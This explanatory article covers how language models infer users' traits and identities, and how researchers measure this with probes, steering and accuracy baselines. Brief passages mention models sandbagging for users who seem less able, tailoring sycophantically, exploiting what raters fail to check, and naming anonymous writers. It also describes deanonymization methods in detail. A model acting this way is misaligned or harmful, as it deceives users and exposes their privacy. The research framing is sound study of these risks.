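# How language models infer who they are talking to, and how to test what they do with it

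## What it means for a language model to infer its user

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict one word or word fragment (a token) at a time, then train it further to answer people in a chat. Most people tell a chatbot little about themselves, but their messages still contain clues. A retired nurse and a fourteen-year-old differ in spelling, vocabulary, subject and tone, and the training text contains plenty of writing by people like both. The *user model* is the set of inferences a language model makes about the person it is answering, whether or not it states them.

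A *trait* is anything a model infers about a person. Traits include demographics such as age, gender and education, as well as expertise, politics, mood and intent. For example, a model might infer whether someone asking about door locks wants to get back into their own house. Traits even extend to personal identity, meaning the person's actual name. A *cue* is the part of the input that carries information about a trait. "I'm a nurse" is an explicit cue because it states the trait, while a question full of ward jargon is an implicit one. Cues can also appear in the *conversation history*, the earlier turns of a chat, which the model reads before it answers the latest message.

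### A user who mentions the Eiffel Tower

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group Transluce, opens with a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower, then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar without naming a second currency. The model gives the rate for the euro, as if the user were French. Choi and colleagues call this an inference for two reasons. The assumption is consistent, since the model also answers "Paris" when asked about "the capital". It also changes with the input, since the answers use a Japanese context if the user mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead. Two messages that differ in only one cue, such as the landmark here, form a *minimal pair*.

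The inference may well be wrong, since an American just back from a week in Paris can also talk about the Eiffel Tower. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the user model as who the model takes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is. Choi and colleagues test for what they call a revealed belief by adding a follow-up question whose answer depends on the trait being inferred, such as where to renew a driving licence, and noting what the reply assumes about the user.

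The gap between a model's belief about its user and the truth appears in real chats. The PRISM dataset pairs conversations with the participants' own survey answers. On this dataset, a tool that Choi and colleagues built to read gender from inside Llama-3.1-8B matched users' actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. A tester who scores the tool only against users' actual gender will miss some of what the model acts on.

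### Why people care

*Personalisation* means fitting an answer to the individual user, whether or not the user asked for it. Some of it is welcome. An eight-year-old and a physics postgraduate need different explanations of gravity, and a chatbot that never personalised its answers would be tiresome.

Privacy is the most obvious worry, since people may not want an airline's chatbot to work out their ethnicity from a complaint about luggage. Unequal treatment is another. A model might give worse answers than it could to users who seem less able to judge them, which the older research calls *sandbagging*. It might also tell users what their inferred views or identity suggest they want to hear, which is *tailored sycophancy*. And if a model's behaviour depends on who seems to be asking, a safety test run by one kind of user may be a poor guide to how it behaves with another. Holmov and colleagues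 found that changing the user intent a model had inferred changed whether it refused the same harmful request.

Choi and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for judging tailoring, which is whether a fully informed user would endorse it. This is hard to apply while so little is known about how tailoring to inferred traits affects people over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) studies the longer-run effects of personalised models, but it conditioned its models only on stated attributes and describes inferred attributes as an important gap.

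### Guessing the writer before and after chatbots

People were inferring things about writers from their prose long before language models existed. In the late nineteenth century the American physicist Thomas Mendenhall compared word lengths in Bacon, Marlowe and Shakespeare. In the 1960s two statisticians attributed all twelve disputed Federalist Papers to James Madison by counting filler words such as "of" and "upon", whose rates hold fairly steady whatever the topic. This statistical study of style is called stylometry. Researchers in a neighbouring field, author profiling, try to infer what sort of person wrote a text, and by the 2000s they were training classifiers to sort writers by gender, age, native language and personality. Those classifiers needed labelled examples and someone who wanted the answer. A chatbot can infer such traits without labelled examples or anyone asking it to,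 and it also writes the reply to the person whose traits it has inferred.

The 2024 post *Language Models Model Us* tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could infer personal traits from a person's writing. The model read about 300 words of each writer's essays from 2012 OkCupid dating profiles and gave a one-word answer for each trait. Its accuracy was compared with the *majority baseline*, the score obtained by always guessing the most common group. GPT-3.5 got gender right 86% of the time against a baseline of 50%, ethnicity 82% against 60%, and education 79% against 56%. On sexual orientation it scored 67%, below the 93% baseline from always answering "straight".

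Two checks make the gender result more believable. Dropping every profile that contained gendered words lowered accuracy by only about two points. On student essays written too recently to be in GPT-3.5's training data, accuracy fell to 80%, but those essays were on set topics, which reveal less about the writer. The post also recounts an earlier surprise, in which an early version of GPT-4 named the pseudonymous blogger Gwern, with 92% confidence, from a single 300-word comment. Gwern is a very prolific writer, so that case is weak evidence of what a model could do with an ordinary person's text.

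### Why prediction rewards a guess about the writer

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains why a model like GPT-3.5 might learn to guess demographics even though nobody asked its developers for that ability. It claims that models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. It also claims that these representations causally affect what the model writes next.

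His demonstration uses an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, whom it never identifies. The best prediction of an article's next proposition weighs up the possible authors:

P(next | text so far) = sum over authors of P(author | text so far) × P(next | author)

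Suppose that A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and that authors pick propositions at random. A predictor that ignores authorship will always give the next proposition a 1/2 chance of coming from A. But after a single A-proposition, the author is an A-believer with probability 2/3 and a believer in everything with probability 1/3, so the chance that the next proposition also comes from A is 5/6. After five A-propositions, it is above 98%. Training penalises bad predictions, so it pushes the network towards tracking the author, even though no label identifies the author.

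Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network on them. A simple classifier, given only the network's internal state at the fifth token, identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. Under the simplifications above, that is about as well as any method could do with five propositions, because one in sixteen authors who believe everything will draw all five from the same side by chance. The experiment also supported the second claim. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

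Real authors are not lists of propositions, and Andreas says the evidence from real models covers only narrow aspects of what a person believes or wants, all in English. His clearest example from a real model is a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without star ratings. A single unit came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit's value high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

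### Why the habit survives assistant training

In a chat, the model has to continue the text with someone else's reply to the user. Guessing about the user still helps predict that reply, because replies in the training text depended on who was asking. A forum regular, for example, doesn't answer a beginner the way they would answer a colleague. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a forum thread requires simulating the participants, including their goals and writing styles.

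A model fresh from this first stage of training, called a base model, can already serve as a crude assistant if the developer lays out a document as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and has the model fill in the assistant's part. Post-training, the second stage, trains the model to give more helpful and less harmful replies. Marks and colleagues hold that this mostly selects and refines one character out of the many the model could already produce. Part of their evidence is that tools for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features, when fitted before post-training, usually still work afterwards. If the model's concepts carry over, its concepts for kinds of people presumably do too, though the theory is about the assistant character and covers the user much less. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that the account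 may fit less well as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training. The study used multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly until the prompt asserted a wrong answer, and looked for the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) through which the assertion changed the model's answer. Seven of the ten strongest heads were the same in both versions, so post-training built on an existing mechanism. Post-training also strengthened it, raising the average effect of the ten strongest heads from 0.051 to 0.116, on a scale where 1 means that a head accounts for the whole switch to the wrong answer. General answer-retrieval heads barely changed.

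That evidence comes from one small model, and an asserted answer is an explicit cue, unlike a mood or an education level that the model has to guess. The prompts could not use "I believe", because a base model has no settled convention that "I" is the user. Post-training introduces that convention, and *Language Models Model Us* conjectures that it also introduces a special role for the current user, separate from text authors in general. Choi and colleagues also point to an incentive. Much post-training rewards the answers that human raters prefer, and raters differ, so a model that can tell what sort of person is judging can score better, either by being more useful to that person or by exploiting what they fail to check.

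### Four links, and where they break

The Eiffel Tower case contains a chain of four links:

1. **Cue.** The message contains something that bears on a trait, here the name of a Paris landmark.
2. **Inference.** The model can get from the cue to the trait: this user is probably French.
3. **Internal representation.** The trait is present in the model's *activations* while it works on the user's actual question. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer for each token, and they change with every input.
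4. **Changed answer.** The reply differs because of that representation, and the user gets euros.

Any link can hold even when the next one fails. Researchers test the third link with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a trait from the model's activations. They test the step from the third link to the fourth with *steering*, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction to see whether the answers change.

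A cue can be there and go to waste. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, collected German chat messages, some by students and some by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human readers could tell the two kinds apart fairly well, and so could a classifier that only counted short runs of words. Yet when he asked four commercial models, none of them labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI, and two of the four had written those messages. (The trait here is whether the writer is human at all, which is an odd one, but the break would look the same for age or politics.)

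A model that guesses a user's traits correctly when asked does not necessarily guess them when it is not asked. *Language Models Model Us* asked GPT-3.5 directly, which may have prompted a computation that an ordinary request for restaurant tips would not. Probes are meant to settle this, but a probe can succeed by detecting the cue in the text rather than an inference the model drew from it. Yida Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B with accuracies between 0.91 and 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) matched that range using word and letter counts from the users' messages, without a language model. The model may still represent these traits, but the probe accuracies do not establish that it does.

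Models can also fail in the opposite way, by holding information internally that their answers don't reflect. In six open-weight models, Laubrock's probes separated human from AI text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts backwards. Post-training made those answers worse on average, but it repaired the models' answers on a second task, judging whether negated statements were true. Asking a model is therefore an unreliable way to test what it has inferred. When Choi and colleagues asked the larger Llama-3.1-70B for the gender of PRISM users, it was right 26% of the time in free text and 6% in multiple choice, while their reading of its internal state was right 47% of the time. Scores that far below a coin toss probably reflect evasive answers more than bad guesses.

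A trait that can be read from a model's activations may not be the one that drives its behaviour. One of Choi and colleagues' tools read only a middle layer of the smaller Llama. They could edit the activations until that tool reported a different trait, but the model's answers changed much less than the tool's reading did.

A model's answer can clearly assume a trait of the user without basing it on any cue about them. Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to write a story about the user after a PRISM conversation, where hints about the person are faint. The main character was almost always female because of how the request was worded. They did not see this problem in their synthetic data, where instructions placed before the chat gave much clearer evidence of the trait.

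## Testing how well a model can guess a writer's traits

The direct way to test whether a model can infer a trait from a person's writing is to show it the writing and ask. This is the natural place to start because it needs no access to the model's internals and works on commercial models. However, it measures only what the model infers when asked, and probes are needed to study what it infers without being asked.

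### The procedure

1. Collect texts whose authors reported their own traits, from the setting that matters. For a chatbot, that means messages to a chatbot.
2. Remove explicit statements of the trait, so that repeating "I'm 62" does not count as an inference.
3. Ask the model for its guess in a fixed format.
4. Compare its score with the majority baseline and with people who guessed from the same text.

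The second step requires judgment because people can reveal a trait without stating it. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Their screening model flagged personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, but very little of it was a plain statement of demographics. About 1.5% of the flagged messages concerned age and 0.3% gender, compared with 25% for jobs and education. Someone who mentions revising for their school-leaving exams has come close to stating an age, and the tester has to decide whether to count that as stating it.

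The same model can also score very differently depending on whether the prompt discourages guessing or requires it. A prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) allows concrete indirect clues, but tells the model not to guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference. A prompt like that measures how often the evidence meets the model's threshold for answering. To measure how much a determined reader could infer from the text, the tester has to require a best guess.

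### When 72% is barely better than nothing

In an invented test of 1,000 writers, 700 are native speakers of English and 300 are not. A model labels 600 of the native speakers and 120 of the others correctly, for an accuracy of 72%. Always answering "native" would score 70%. Compared with that rule, the model gets 120 more non-native speakers right but 100 more native speakers wrong, and luck could easily produce a net gain of 20.

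Still, the guesses carry some information. The model correctly labels 86% of the native speakers and 40% of the others, which averages 63%. The "always native" rule labels all the native speakers correctly and none of the others, so it averages 50%. This average across groups, called balanced accuracy, is the better measure of whether a model can tell the groups apart, while plain accuracy is better for estimating how many users it would label correctly.

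Many papers give an F1 score instead. For each group, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's guesses of that group that are right) with recall (the share of the group's members that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the groups' F1 scores, and weighted F1 gives larger groups more weight. The invented model gets a macro F1 of 0.64 and a weighted F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.41 and 0.58 for always guessing "native". The baseline for the model's weighted F1 is therefore 0.58, not the 0.70 that would apply if 0.71 were an accuracy.

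### Labels from readers and labels from writers

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) began the modern version of this test in *Beyond Memorization*. They gave nine models the comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked them to guess eight traits. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and the right answer was among its first three guesses 95.2% of the time, though this is easier to achieve when a trait has only a few possible values. It scored 98% on sex, 86% on location and 78% on age, but only 63% on income, which had just 40 labels. In one illustration, a commenter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

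Those Reddit users had not reported their traits, so Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and writing the labels themselves. They could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in harder cases, while the models saw only the comments. They kept the 1,066 labels, out of 1,184, that they were at least "quite certain" of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often the model agreed with careful readers about traits those readers could infer. Profiles that revealed nothing got no label, so the model could not be marked wrong on them. The comments also came from forums chosen because people were likely to reveal personal details there.

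About a quarter of the original labels were at the easiest of five difficulty levels, where the writer often stated the trait directly. When Staab and colleagues ran a commercial anonymiser over the comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The 55% figure comes from a test closer to the procedure's second step, and it is still high for an open-ended question.

The comparison of cost and time is less open to these doubts. The models needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that the human labellers did. A person took roughly thirteen minutes to read one profile, which used to give fair protection to people nobody had much reason to profile.

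Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, used two datasets, one from Debate.org and one from Reddit. Debate.org let users state their party, and 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats had done so. Because the groups are nearly equal, random guessing gives a macro F1 of 0.5. Reddit users state no party, so Lee and colleagues labelled people according to which of two partisan forums received their comments well, then excluded those forums from the text the models read. Five human annotators who read samples of the users' comments agreed with these labels 85% of the time individually and 92% by majority vote. This agreement supports the labels, but it is not a human baseline for the model, since the annotators did not do the model's task.

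GPT-4o did only modestly better than chance when guessing from a single text, with a macro F1 of 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. Combining its guesses across a user's texts improved the results, particularly when Lee and colleagues counted only the guesses the model was most confident about. On topics other than politics, this method reached 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit.

Posts filed under topics other than politics can still be political. A debate filed under health, for example, may well be about abortion. On Debate.org, models guessed a user's party almost as well from posts about religion as from posts about politics (0.74 against 0.75), but less well from posts about sport, music and fashion. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after removing texts that trained classifiers marked as political, and the models still did well. Words associated with confident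 guesses included "Tesla" in discussions of cars and "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music, which a filter for politics would be unlikely to remove.

### Guessing from real chat histories

Zaman and Garimella's ChatGPT histories are closer to what a chatbot receives than public posts are, since people often post to tell others about themselves. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users stated their demographics, which left 1,057 people with enough text. They then asked Llama-3.3-70B for each person's country, gender and age bracket, and compared its answers with those the people had given themselves. The table gives weighted F1 and includes, as a second comparison, a conventional classifier (XGBoost) trained on features of the messages.

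| Trait | Always the largest group | XGBoost | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

In plain accuracy, the model scores about 76% on gender, where always answering "male" would score 66%. On age, it barely beats the conventional classifier. The country result is impressive, but country is also the trait for which the cleaning was weakest. The filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, but not about where someone lives. The paper is also unclear about whether the model's input still contained place names. Brazilians were also identifiable because they wrote in Portuguese, which removing personal statements would not hide.

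The same model did the filtering and the guessing. Zaman and Garimella count this as a strength because the guesser has no knowledge that the filter lacked. The drawback is that any statement the filter failed to recognise still reaches the guesser.

The errors fell unevenly across groups. The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in that age group. It correctly identified 95% of the Indian users but only 53% of the Pakistani ones. In 124 cases it guessed a country outside the four in the study, and 113 of those guesses were the United States or the United Kingdom. In explaining its guesses, it treated technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American and modern interests as a sign of youth. A model's stated reasons don't prove what drove its guesses, but the errors here are what those reasons would produce.

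This also weakens one of the study's more alarming results, that most of the gender signal appears in the first 5% of a history. Zaman and Garimella measured how much text the model needed before its guess became correct and stayed correct. For men, the median was 5%, the smallest amount they tried. But a model that guesses "male" unless the text changes that guess can be right about a man from the start without having detected anything. The median for women, 20%, is probably a better guide to how much text the model needs to infer gender. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) also got only weak trait guesses from real chats.

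### Guesses with nothing to go on

A tester can check whether a model falls back on a default guess, such as "male", when the text contains no evidence. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions such as "How do I improve my credit score?" and asked them to infer the author's gender, race, wealth, location and education. For each trait, a model could choose one of two options or decline to answer. The questions had no known authors, so the researchers could not score the guesses for accuracy. They counted how often each model named a group, and held that the ideal rate was zero.

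GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed the writer's traits almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models were not consistently more cautious than smaller ones, which suggests that training choices matter more than size. When models did guess, they mostly described the same kind of person, someone white, urban, well off and well educated, and usually male. Given a question about preparing for a cruise, one model inferred that the writer was a woman because of the interest in planning ahead, and that she had a high income because of the price of cruises.

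Whether guessing this way is a failure depends on what the model was supposed to do. The prompt told it to infer, and a model forced to guess without evidence is most often right if it names the largest group. The majority baseline does the same thing, but here it counts as an error. The questions also carry a little evidence, since people who ask about cruises are presumably richer than average. Panda and colleagues would answer that a statistical tendency is no basis for attributing a race to an individual, and that a model that does so on request may also do it unasked. A prompt that encouraged abstention removed nearly all the guesses about gender and race, so these guesses are easy to prevent in most of these models, but guesses about education were more persistent.

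The researchers also checked whether the guesses affect ordinary answers. For three models, they compared the answer to a question that specified no gender with answers written for a man and for a woman. The unspecified answer was slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. The differences were small, and the question's topic could explain them. For questions GPT-4.1 mini thought were from men, the distance was 0.93 to the man's version and 0.96 to the woman's. If a question about childcare already gets an answer that fits a stereotype of women, specifying a woman will change little, even if the model never considered who was asking.

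### Expertise and personality

Guessing a user's expertise is easier to justify than guessing their race, because a chatbot needs to pitch its explanation at some level. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025) studied 515 conversations in which people used a chatbot to find a bicycle, laptop or other product matching a short story. Everyone first rated their own expertise and then took a test of 30 factual statements about the product. The two measures agreed only weakly. Self-described novices found the right product more often (44%) than self-described experts (36%), but when people were grouped by test score, experts did better (40%) than novices (36%). Neither gap is large for groups of this size, but the mismatch between the two measures is enough reason not to rely on users' own ratings of their expertise, which complicates the first step of the procedure.

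The models did poorly at predicting the test scores. A small classifier trained on the conversations had the highest accuracy, 52%, which it reached by mostly answering "Intermediate". The cut-offs put roughly three fifths of the participants in that group, so always answering "Intermediate" would do about as well or better. Llama 3.3 had the best macro F1, 0.38, compared with about 0.31 for random guessing. Experts did write differently from novices, mentioning nine technical attributes per conversation compared with just under seven. But all the participants were describing needs taken from a story, so they probably left out some of what they would have said when shopping for themselves.

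A single question gives a model even less to work with. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o exam questions as if users had asked them, and had it rate each asker's expertise five times. Agreement among the ratings was 41 for one set of questions and 31 for another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Some of this inconsistency may be justified uncertainty, since a novice can paste in a question full of jargon. Cao and Huang's system first asks the user an average of 1.2 questions, which nearly tripled the accuracy of its estimates. Deployed chatbots may often give replies that are too advanced for the user. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) labelled 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that the reply assumed more expertise than the user had shown in 57% of cases and less in 4%.

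Tests of how well a model can guess personality usually use the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), with the writer's own questionnaire answers as the label. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used 555 interviews about recent events in people's lives. The highest correlation between the model's scores and people's own scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. Repeated runs gave nearly the same scores, so the model's errors were consistent, and a test that checked only for stability would have missed them.

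Other results are better. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that earlier work found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 between models' guesses and self-reports. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had seven commercial models score spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as ratings by people who know the writer. Zhu and colleagues may have made their task harder than necessary. They stripped punctuation and filler phrases from the transcripts, which removes some of the style, and their questionnaire had only two items per trait, which makes the labels noisy and limits how accurate any guesser can be.

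*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) is the personality study closest to everyday chatbot use. According to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), 668 ChatGPT users shared more than 62,000 chats, and a model trained on them reached up to 60% accuracy. That would be a weak result if the researchers divided each trait into two equal levels, but a strong one if they used five.

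### Why the scores disagree

Results vary partly because models are given different amounts of text. In Zhu and colleagues' interviews, most correlations were below 0.06 when the model was given 100 tokens, and the best rose to about 0.22 with 1,000. The full transcript did not improve on that. Some traits also take more text to infer than others. Zaman and Garimella's model typically needed 70% of a person's history before it settled on the right age bracket, far more than it needed for gender or country.

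The kind of text also matters, and more personal text isn't always better. For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had search and video histories. ChatGPT logs were the best source for age, education and voting preference, but Google searches were better for income, and YouTube searches were clearly better for religion (0.83 against 0.71). People type what they want into a short search, whereas even a request to fix a spreadsheet that runs to pages may contain nothing about its author's religion.

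The traits of simulated users can be easier or harder to guess than those of real users. A model playing a retired farmer writes what it expects a retired farmer to write, so another model may easily guess the role. In Staab and colleagues' simulation, the traits were harder to guess. GPT-4 played both a chatbot that pried for personal information and users told to reveal none, and the chatbot was right about location, age and sex 59% of the time. This is much closer to GPT-4's score on the hardest Reddit labels (69%) than to its overall Reddit score (85.5%), though Staab and colleagues consider it similar to their Reddit results.

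The way writers were selected probably inflates many of the higher scores. Lee and colleagues studied people who declared a party or were popular in a partisan forum, and they warn that such people are more willing than average to signal their politics. People who vote without enthusiasm and never mention it would be harder to classify, and they are missing from the data. The donated chat histories have less of this problem, because every participant had a gender and a country, whether or not their writing showed it.

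A model's score can depend heavily on the form of answer the test asks for. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) used three students' exam answers about happiness, chosen because the youngest writer's was the most formal. Claude Fable 5 identified the seventeen-year-old's answer in 33 of 36 attempts when it was given the three ages and told to match them to the texts. When it was asked to estimate the writer's age without those options, it came within three years, or gave a range that included 17, only 26% of the time. Three other models went from a few correct matches to no correct estimates. Three texts are too few to show how common such errors are, but the results do show that a model can succeed at matching by ruling out the alternatives.

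The same experiment suggests that a model's confidence is not always a reason to trust its guess. In five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the guess was wrong. In Lee and colleagues' political data, by contrast, the most confident guesses were much more accurate than the rest. This is probably because some of the political texts revealed nothing about the writer's politics and others made them obvious, so confidence could track how much each text revealed. Brianne Lee's experiment used the same three texts throughout, which she had chosen to mislead.

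Finally, a model can decline to guess, and there is no neutral way to score that. Suppose it answers for 200 of 1,000 writers and is right about 180 of them. Its accuracy is 90% or 18%, depending on whether the refusals count. Refusals can also make a model look reliable. One of the prompting methods that Cao and Huang tried looked fairly stable on the second set of questions, with an agreement of 70, but it had answered "Unknown" 90% of the time. Refusals were rare in 2023. Of the models Staab and colleagues tested, Google's PaLM 2 models declined most often, on 11% of prompts. With models as reluctant as GPT-5 was in the DAIQ audit, a low score may reflect reluctance to guess more than lack of ability. A tester should therefore report how often the model answered, how often those answers were right, and what happened when it had to choose.

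## Testing whether a model can name the writer

Naming the writer means choosing among everyone who might have written the text, rather than among the few options a trait usually has, so the majority baseline is close to zero. Someone who picked at random from the 3,342 people who reviewed papers for one large AI conference would be right about 0.03% of the time, and a model asked for a reviewer's name doesn't normally get the list. A correct name is therefore strong evidence that the model recognised something. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model can infer that a stranger is young or a nurse but can't produce the stranger's name unless it was in the training data or the text reveals it.

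### One text and no other help

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether models could name the writer, using 18,677 texts. The models received one text at a time, with a prompt that asked for the author, the clues behind the guess and a confidence level, and told them to give their best answer even when unsure. They had no web access, tools, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing.

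A model could pass such a test by remembering the text and its author's name. To prevent that, Desai and colleagues used texts that were either private or very recent. The largest set was 15,136 anonymous reviews written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which never published them. Co-author Hal Daumé III, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, ran this part alone so that the rest of the team never saw the reviews. The recent texts all appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 came out later, but its training data stops in June. The table gives the percentage of texts whose author each model named.

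| Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Recent research papers (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Recent stories (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
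| Recent Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Recent public reviews (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

For papers, naming any co-author counted as a success. Scores were lowest on the public reviews, partly because half of them were AI-written, according to a detector. Fable 5.2 scored 39% on the rest.

Desai and colleagues also report that Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of 165 comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year. The rate was 13% for people with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for people with none. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the 860 users at least once. Every comment was at least 200 words long. Results varied by forum, from 79% in one about the programming language C++ to 13% in one about anthropology. The ICML reviewers are also an easy group to identify, since most people who review for such a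 conference have published research.

### Who gets recognised

The best predictor of whether a model could name a writer was how familiar it said it was with that person. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. When a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 could identify was randomly paired with one it couldn't, the identifiable account had the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Ranking accounts by how much they had posted put the identifiable account higher 78% of the time.

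The model probably recognises these people because its training data included a lot of their writing. Outsiders can't check this directly because developers don't publish that data, but other evidence is consistent with it. Fable 5.2 named the author for 4% of stories by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and for every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there.

More reasoning helped Fable 5.2 most on the 19 Reddit accounts it rated a little familiar, where its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 44% at the highest. On very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed near 90% at every effort level. On unfamiliar ones, it was zero until the highest level, where it reached 8%. A test at default settings can therefore miss people whom someone could identify by running the same model at higher effort.

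A model can identify a writer from citations and subject matter as well as style. Academic reviewers sometimes cite their own papers, and Fable 5.2 named 80% of the public reviewers who did so, against 17% of those who didn't. For 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 received either the title and abstract or five topic keywords, and had to suggest two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the real authors 53% of the time from the title and abstract and 12% from the keywords, compared with 76% when it read the whole paper and said who wrote it. Topic is less useful for identifying reviewers. Given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time, compared with 28% from the review itself.

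Anyone trying to unmask an ICML reviewer would also have the conference's public list of reviewers. With that list in the prompt, Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. It could have scored at most 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

### How far to trust a name

Some models' stated confidence can help a tester decide whether to believe a particular name, which accuracy across the whole test can't do. On the recent texts, when the models gave a confidence of 25% or more, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 53%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 7%. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or higher in only 0.3% of its answers.

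Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but it gave the same answer all five times for only 404 of the 1,240 comments. It was right about 310 of those, or 77%, so a name the model repeats across runs deserves much more trust than one it gives only once.

A model can name a writer confidently and repeatedly and still be wrong if someone has imitated that writer. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and forum, had it write comments in that user's style, and then asked it who wrote them. It attributed at least one imitation to the real user for 45% of the accounts that it knew well and had recognised from real comments.

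### Defences that only partly work

Deleting old posts does not affect models already trained on them. Rewriting text with AI makes its writer somewhat harder to identify. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on the private reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit, but only from 35% to 31% on papers, where the content alone reveals a good deal about who wrote them. Rewriting did little to hide well-known writers. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it named the writer of 32 before rewriting and of 27 or 28 afterwards.

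A model could also refuse to answer. When tested through the API, which lets software send text directly to a model, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused on fewer than 2% of texts, and the other models refused even less often.

### Linking accounts by what people reveal

A person whom no model recognises can still be found. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied whether models can link two profiles of the same person. A model extracts clues from a person's posts, such as jobs, places and interests. A search then narrows a large pool of profiles to a shortlist, and a model checks the most promising match and rates its confidence in it. This method relies mainly on what people say about themselves over many posts, whereas Desai and colleagues' models had one text and whatever they remembered.

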